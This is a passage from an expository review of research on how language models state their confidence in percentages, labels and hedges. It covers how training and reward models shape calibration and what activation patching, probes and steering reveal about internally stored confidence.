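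Whether the model used only a few round numbers also depended on the training targets. After training with the random shifts of up to 0.05, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values on the trivia questions, compared with 12 after training without them. The shifts made no measurable difference to calibration or discrimination, so a wider range of values does not in itself show that a model estimates its own uncertainty more precisely.

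### Training that carries over to words

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, got a very different result when they tested labels and hedges instead of comparisons. They trained three small models to state better percentages, using 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Their method doesn't give the model a target percentage. It looks at the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to writing each whole number *i* from 0 to 100, and penalizes

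$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might write. Say it gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "50" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is 0.058 if the answer is right and 0.698 if it is wrong. If answers of this kind are right with probability $\eta$, the expected penalty for always writing *i* is

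$$\left(\eta - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta),$$

so the model does best by writing the whole number closest to its true chance of being right.

Nothing in this penalty refers to words. Li and colleagues nevertheless asked the trained models to rate their answers as high, medium or low, and the labels improved almost as much as the percentages. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five question sets, four of which played no part in the training:

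| Model | Percentages before | Percentages after | Labels before | Labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

They also asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words. It wrote sentences such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. With training, the AUROC of these hedges rose from 0.62 to 0.68, about the same as for the trained percentages. Their calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while that of the percentages fell further, from 0.28 to 0.11. The model's improvement at separating right answers from wrong ones carried over almost completely to its own wording, but its improvement in calibration did so only partly.

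Training that improves a model's percentages doesn't always improve its labels. Li and colleagues retrained the same models with LACIE, an earlier method that teaches a model to prefer replies that are right and confident or wrong and unconfident. LACIE raised the AUROC of the percentages by 0.03 for both Llama and Qwen, but lowered the AUROC of the labels by 0.06 for Llama and 0.02 for Qwen. So with the same models and questions, whether the gains extended to both formats depended on the training method.

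We can only guess why training on percentages improves labels but not comparisons. Text often links "high" with 90% and "low" with 20%, so a model that learns when to write a low number may also have learned when to write a low label. Labels and percentages also each concern one answer at a time, while a comparison involves two questions. The two experiments also differ in their models, penalties and length of training, and any of these might matter more. The near-equal scores are encouraging, but Li and colleagues didn't report whether the labels and percentages agreed question by question.

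### Rewards that discourage hedging

The experiments above trained models to state their confidence well. Ordinary training from human preferences has other aims, but it affects confidence as a side effect. To see how this training treats hedges, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues scored statements with a reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a *strengthener* such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and statements with a *weakener*, or hedge, averaged -1.86.

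These numbers mean more when turned into preferences. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with $e^{r}$ in place of the rating, where *r* is the reward. If this one does, the chance that it prefers a typical plain statement to a typical hedged one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4.03+1.86)}} \approx 0.997.$$

Training against a scorer that favors answers without "I think" strongly pushes a model to drop the phrase, whether or not the answer is doubtful. Consistent with this, models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models tuned without human preferences did the opposite.

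The dislike of hedges apparently came from the human raters, who marked hedges down. The raters didn't reward strengtheners either, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). They preferred a plain "It was Jefferson" to both "I think it was Jefferson" and "It was definitely Jefferson".

Training can also push numerical confidence upward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues added explicit confidence scores to pairs of better and worse replies. Without the scores, the reward models they examined reliably preferred the better reply. With the scores, the models leaned towards replies that claimed high confidence.

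Both results concern models from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have changed their reward models since. The results count against the idea that raters prefer modest sentences, and that training therefore adds "I think" to free answers while leaving the stated percentages accurate. These reward models favored confidence in both formats. A hedge that remained after such training was more likely to be there despite the reward than because of it, and a lack of expressed doubt is more likely to be an artifact of the training.

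Other rewards can encourage hedging, however. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions and rewards them for getting individual claims right. Since vague claims are hard to mark as wrong, a model could raise its score by hedging everything. To prevent this, the method allows a number of uncertain phrases that depends on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by

$$e^{-0.1 \times \text{excess hedges}}.$$

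One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The need for this penalty supports the idea that models may hedge to avoid being marked wrong, though it doesn't show how often they would do so without it. The penalty could be another reason that confidence varies by format, because it penalizes excess hedges in captions but not stated percentages.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

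Some developers now reward calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied several methods of this kind. The simplest, RLCR, has the model answer a question and state a confidence *c*, and then gives it the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards right answers and the second penalizes miscalibrated confidence.

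In this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values that it happens to write, and most models rarely write low ones. In three models that Wang and colleagues tested before training, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers got high values too. They show that this slows learning. If the model writes value *i* with probability $\pi_i$ and earns an expected reward of $u_i$ for it, then the pressure to write that value more often is

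$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where *J* is the model's current average reward.

For example, suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right half of the time, but it writes 95% 98 times out of 100 and 50% the other two. Writing 50% earns 0.2025 more reward on average, but the training pressure towards 50% is only about 0.004. The pressure would be 0.05, nearly 13 times as strong, if the model already wrote each value half of the time. Training therefore does little to correct a habit of writing 95%, even when the rewards favour honesty.

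Training on mathematics with RLCR reduced Qwen3 8B's calibration error in that subject from 0.34 to 0.14 and raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. But the model's stated confidence remained concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one hard set of problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Rewarding only correct answers barely changed either measure on mathematics (calibration error 0.32, AUROC 0.73) and made calibration on general questions slightly worse.

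As a remedy, Wang and colleagues show the model examples across the whole range of confidence before training it with rewards. Each example's target is the average of the share of 50 sampled answers to the question that were right and the mark for this particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. This first stage followed by RLCR lowered the calibration error on mathematics to 0.09 and raised AUROC to 0.86.

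The first stage didn't cover general questions, but training on it alone reduced calibration error on them from 0.47 to 0.25. The model stated lower confidence, which on average was closer to its accuracy. However, AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, meaning that the model's confidence was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

They also tried RLCR with four ways of stating confidence. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with three labels, 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. Three labels produce many ties, which probably explains part of the gap. The results show that the same reward can leave confidence more informative in one format than in another, even when each format gets its own training. Because they trained a separate model for each format, the results don't show whether a reward for accurate percentages would also improve the labels.

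### Comparing 30 base and tuned models

Developers rarely publish what they rewarded, so another approach is to compare finished models before and after tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, did this with 16 base models and 14 tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight sets of questions with fixed options, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The study calls this rating "linguistic" confidence, but it is a number and not a hedge. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the option probability:

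| Measure | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages of different settings | 0.26 | -0.005 |
| Average correlation within a setting | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Calibration error of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |

A setting is one combination of a model, a question set and a prompt. Tuning eliminated the relation between the two formats according to the first row. It made the relation slightly stronger according to the second, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.054).

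The two rows measure different things. For the first, the researchers averaged the ratings and the option probabilities in every setting and correlated the averages. For the second, they correlated the two measures over the individual questions in each setting and averaged the results. If *X* is the option probability, *Y* is the rating and *s* is the setting, the covariance over all questions splits into two parts:

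$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar{X}_s, \bar{Y}_s) + \mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid s)\bigr].$$

The first row of the table depends only on the first part and the second row only on the second part, so the values in one row can fall while those in the other rise.

Three settings with tuned models might have average option probabilities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 and average ratings of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90. The correlation between these averages is 0, because they are all near the top of the scale and differ only slightly. Within each setting, the model may still give lower ratings to the questions with lower option probabilities. Three settings with base models might have average probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and average ratings of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75. These averages rise together even if the ratings within each setting are random.

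Zhang and colleagues found this kind of compression. Tuned models' option probabilities were often close to 1, and their ratings were usually high. The same compression explains a result that makes the two measures look even more consistent, a correlation of 0.48 between their per-setting averages when base and tuned models are pooled. Tuned models scored higher than base models on both measures, and that difference produces a correlation that neither group has on its own.

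Only the within-setting figure measures whether two formats agree about particular answers. It is low in both groups, and lower than the median of 0.36 that Kumaran found for numbers and option probabilities in larger models. On this evidence, tuning neither created the disagreement between formats nor removed it. In two further tests with free answers, tuned models' ratings usually followed semantic entropy more closely than base models' ratings did, so tuning may have helped there.

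The rise in calibration error is clearer, and it supports Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues over Tao and colleagues on whether tuning harms calibration. Tuning seems to have raised the ratings overall more than it changed their order, as the targets did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from their prompts. Base models saw two worked examples with confidence ratings of 4, 5 or 6, while tuned models got instructions instead, in some cases with a rating of 2 to illustrate the format. When both worked examples had the same rating, the models' own ratings clustered together and followed the option probabilities less well. If the 2 had any effect on the tuned models, though, it should have lowered their ratings. Ratings also rose when the researchers first added a remark unrelated to the question, whether it was that the model's last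 answer was perfect, that its last answer was full of mistakes, or something about a toaster.

In a regression, the average and spread of the ratings predicted the mismatch between formats better than whether a model was tuned. Tuning may still contribute to the mismatch. If it pushes the ratings into a narrow range near the top, then adjusting for that range removes much of tuning's effect from the result. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about causes.

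### What trained confidence says about honesty

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can produce format-specific confidence. The models only learned to imitate target replies, so they had no reason to hide anything. Models trained to state their confidence as a percentage improved at that but stayed almost the same at comparing confidence, and the reverse was true of models trained on comparisons. Someone who didn't know how such a model was trained might suspect it of admitting doubt in one format and concealing it in the other, when it had simply practised only one of them.

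Agreement between formats is no easier to interpret, because developers can train for it too. Suppose a developer assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every popular misconception and trains a model to match those values in its percentages, labels and comparisons. The formats would agree, but the confidence would be wrong in all of them. The model's internal estimates might match its stated confidence, or it might have better estimates that never reach its output. Its replies would be the same in both cases, so more questions in the same formats couldn't distinguish them.

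## Evidence from inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also inspect and change the computation between the question and the reply. The model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. If the model uses the same internal signal in several formats, changing that signal should change its replies in all of them.

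### Confidence stored before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model assesses its answer only when it reaches a request for a rating, or does so while processing the answer and stores the result. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, each followed by a line break and then a request for one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the line break can't depend on that request. If changing those activations changes the label, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before it reached the request.

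The researchers replaced the input for each answer with an average taken from other answers, so that the model could no longer judge the original answer. The model's confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, and left the averaged input in place. This recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, it would return to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the next token instead recovered nothing (-1.4%).

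The restored activations might have brought back the content of the answer rather than a judgement of it, so Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. When an answer with a high rating received the activations of one with a low rating, its rating dropped, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings.

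They repeated the experiments with confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 and again found effects at the line break, in earlier layers than the effects at the end of the prompt. They give the sizes of these effects only in charts. For a third format, a number from 0 to 9, they stopped the last token of the prompt from using the activations at the line break. This changed about 21% of the numbers, compared with about 10% when they instead stopped it from using the token after the line break. Blocking the last token from using the line break had no effect on labels, perhaps because the information can also travel through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in the label prompt. When they stopped every later token from using the line break, about 20% of the labels changed.

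All three prompts open with the same sentence, followed by the question and the answer, so for a given answer the activations at the line break should be the same whichever format comes next. If a label and a number disagree, the difference must arise later, as the model turns the stored information into a reply. The two formats could use different parts of that information, but Kumaran and colleagues analysed each format separately, so their results don't show how much those parts overlap.

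The stored information goes beyond how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the labels, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. The researchers interpret this additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But activations contain thousands of numbers, so some of the 38% could come from anything that correlates with high ratings, such as a familiar topic.

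The line break isn't always essential. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring or swapping the activations at the line break still changed the ratings, but erasing the information there had no effect. The reasoning text also contained information about confidence, especially near its end, so the model could probably use that instead.

### Predicting passes from activations

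In Gemma 3, probes could also read information about confidence from the token after the line break, but changing it there did not affect the labels. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* includes both kinds of test. In its behavioural results, ratings predicted passes better than they predicted correctness.

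The probes used Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered each of 2,000 SimpleQA questions, before the prompt had mentioned the option to pass. One probe predicted whether the model would later pass, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. The model's labels, numbers and option probabilities together predicted its passes with an AUROC of about 0.82. The gap was larger in Gemma 3, where the probe reached 0.95 and the three measures together reached 0.65. So the activations contained a good deal of information about the later decision that the confidence measures didn't capture.

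This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had already decided to pass. It later saw the same question and answer again, and whatever made it pass then, such as an unfamiliar name, could already have been detectable in its activations. A probe predicted passes with an AUROC of only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the options and the answer, so most of the predictive information came from the options, the answer or both.

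Kumaran also compared the directions in which the two Gemma 4 probes read the activations. The *cosine* of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was -0.01 in Gemma 4 and -0.025 in Gemma 3. He takes this as a sign that the model represents its readiness to answer separately from correctness. This is rather weak evidence, because even two random directions are usually almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Gemma 4 also passed almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so there was little overlap between passing and correctness for the probes to detect.

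The steering experiment is more informative. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations after 100 answers with high labels and subtracted the average for 100 answers with low labels. He did the same for option probability. To isolate what was specific to the labels, he removed the part of the label vector $w$ that pointed the same way as the option-probability vector:

$$w_{\perp} = w - (w \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u},$$

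where $\hat{u}$ is the option-probability vector scaled to length 1. He then added the remaining vector, or its opposite, to the activations at the point where the model was about to choose between answering and passing, and tested this on 200 other questions.

Steering towards low confidence made the model pass more often. Steering towards high confidence made it pass slightly less often, but there was little room for a reduction, because it normally passed on only about 15% of questions. (The study shows the sizes of these shifts in a chart and gives no figures.)

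A vector derived from labels changed answer-or-pass decisions, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that one signal affects more than one format. But the option-probability vector still changed the decisions after Kumaran removed its overlap with the label vector. The decision to pass therefore seems to depend on at least two partly separate signals, so a single confidence signal behind every format is probably too simple an explanation.

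### Parts of the model that raise the number

Even when several formats share an internal confidence signal, a model can overstate its confidence in one of them. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence when it gives that confidence as a number from 0 to 99. They studied the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

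The researchers took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the right answer. They analyzed only the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then estimated how much each *attention head* and *MLP block* contributed to the model's preference for high numbers, such as 85, over low ones, such as 15. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token's activations separately.

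Eight of the ten top-ranked components in Qwen were the same across three sets of questions, as were seven of the ten in Llama. In a larger Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, nine of the ten were the same across two sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections between components, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

This overlap shows that the mechanism is similar across questions, but not that it is similar across formats, because the model gave a number from 0 to 99 each time. To test that, researchers would have to ask for another kind of reply, such as a label, and check whether the same components still ranked highest. Rewording the request for a number wouldn't be enough.

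Such a test would be worthwhile because Zhao and colleagues measured the effect at the last token of the prompt, when the model has already processed the request for a number. The components could therefore belong to the step that turns a stored judgement into a number, and labels might not depend on them. If so, the components would be a good candidate for a trained artifact specific to numbers. But they could equally raise confidence in every format.

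Some of these components may instead favour the model's own answers and have little to do with numbers. In the cases the researchers chose, only the wrong answers were the model's own, and Kim and Kang found that models give more confidence to answers they would have written themselves.

Steering the ten leading components on one set of questions reduced the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. But Llama's Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was best at a milder setting (0.146) and worsened to 0.161 at the steering setting with the lowest calibration error. The stronger steering probably brought Llama's stated confidence closer to its average accuracy but made that confidence less useful for finding errors.

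### How a shared signal can produce weak correlations

If a shared signal alone determined stated confidence, the invariance argument implies that the ranking of questions would be the same in every format. A weak rank correlation between two formats therefore requires another cause, such as noise, very coarse replies or information that affects only one format.

In the layer of Gemma 3 where its passes were easiest to predict, the vectors for labels and option probabilities pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.80. But the labels and option probabilities themselves had a rank correlation of only 0.32 on the same questions. The vectors are differences between averages over many answers, so whatever affects one measure on a particular question largely cancels out.

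Noise probably explains part of the weak agreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared two labels that Gemma 3 gave to the same answer, one when it wrote the answer and one when it saw the answer in a later prompt. The two had a correlation of 0.63. On SimpleQA, Kumaran found a rank correlation of 0.38 between the same model's labels and numbers. If 0.63 is a fair estimate of the reliability of both formats, the correlation without noise would be

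$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.63}} \approx 0.60.$$

On these assumptions, about 38% of the variation in the labels is shared with the numbers, 25% is stable but specific to labels, and 37% changes from one request to the next. These estimates are rough because the two correlations come from different sets of questions and nobody measured the reliability of the numbers. They suggest that noise accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement in this model.

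The shared signal may also be coarse. When Kumaran placed Gemma 4's answers along the direction that predicted passes, they formed two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Suppose two formats both rank every answer in the small cluster below every answer in the large one, but order the answers within each cluster independently of each other. If the small cluster contains a share $t$ of the answers, the rank correlation is

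$$\rho = 3t(1-t) = 3 \times 0.157 \times 0.843 \approx 0.40.$$

Both formats would separate the two groups perfectly, and moving an answer from one group to the other would change both reports. The correlation would still fall well short of the 0.60 that the Qwen2.5 experiment required. Kumaran and colleagues also found stored confidence in Qwen2.5 7B, which belongs to the model family used in that experiment. If the model turned stored information into a reply through a separate final step for each format, that would also fit the failure of training to transfer between percentages and comparisons.

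These three studies did not test confidence rankings, which require the model to combine information about two questions, or hedges in free sentences, which may depend on a different signal. In "I think it was Jefferson", the model writes the hedge before the answer, so activations stored after the answer can't have caused it. Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just before the answer held much less information about the later rating than activations after it, and restoring the earlier activations did not bring confidence back. An opening "I think" may therefore reflect how difficult or familiar the question looks, while a percentage can also reflect the finished answer.

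The interventions also require access to a model's activations, which companies don't give to users of closed models. Outside researchers therefore can't test directly whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro stores confidence in a similar way.

The role of training is also open, because the experiments used models that were already tuned. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instructing a model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" and seeing where its activations change. A change at the line break would mean that the instruction alters the stored judgement, while a change only at the end of the prompt would mean that it alters how the model reports that judgement. Comparing a base model with its tuned version in the same way could show at which of these two stages training adds or removes doubt.
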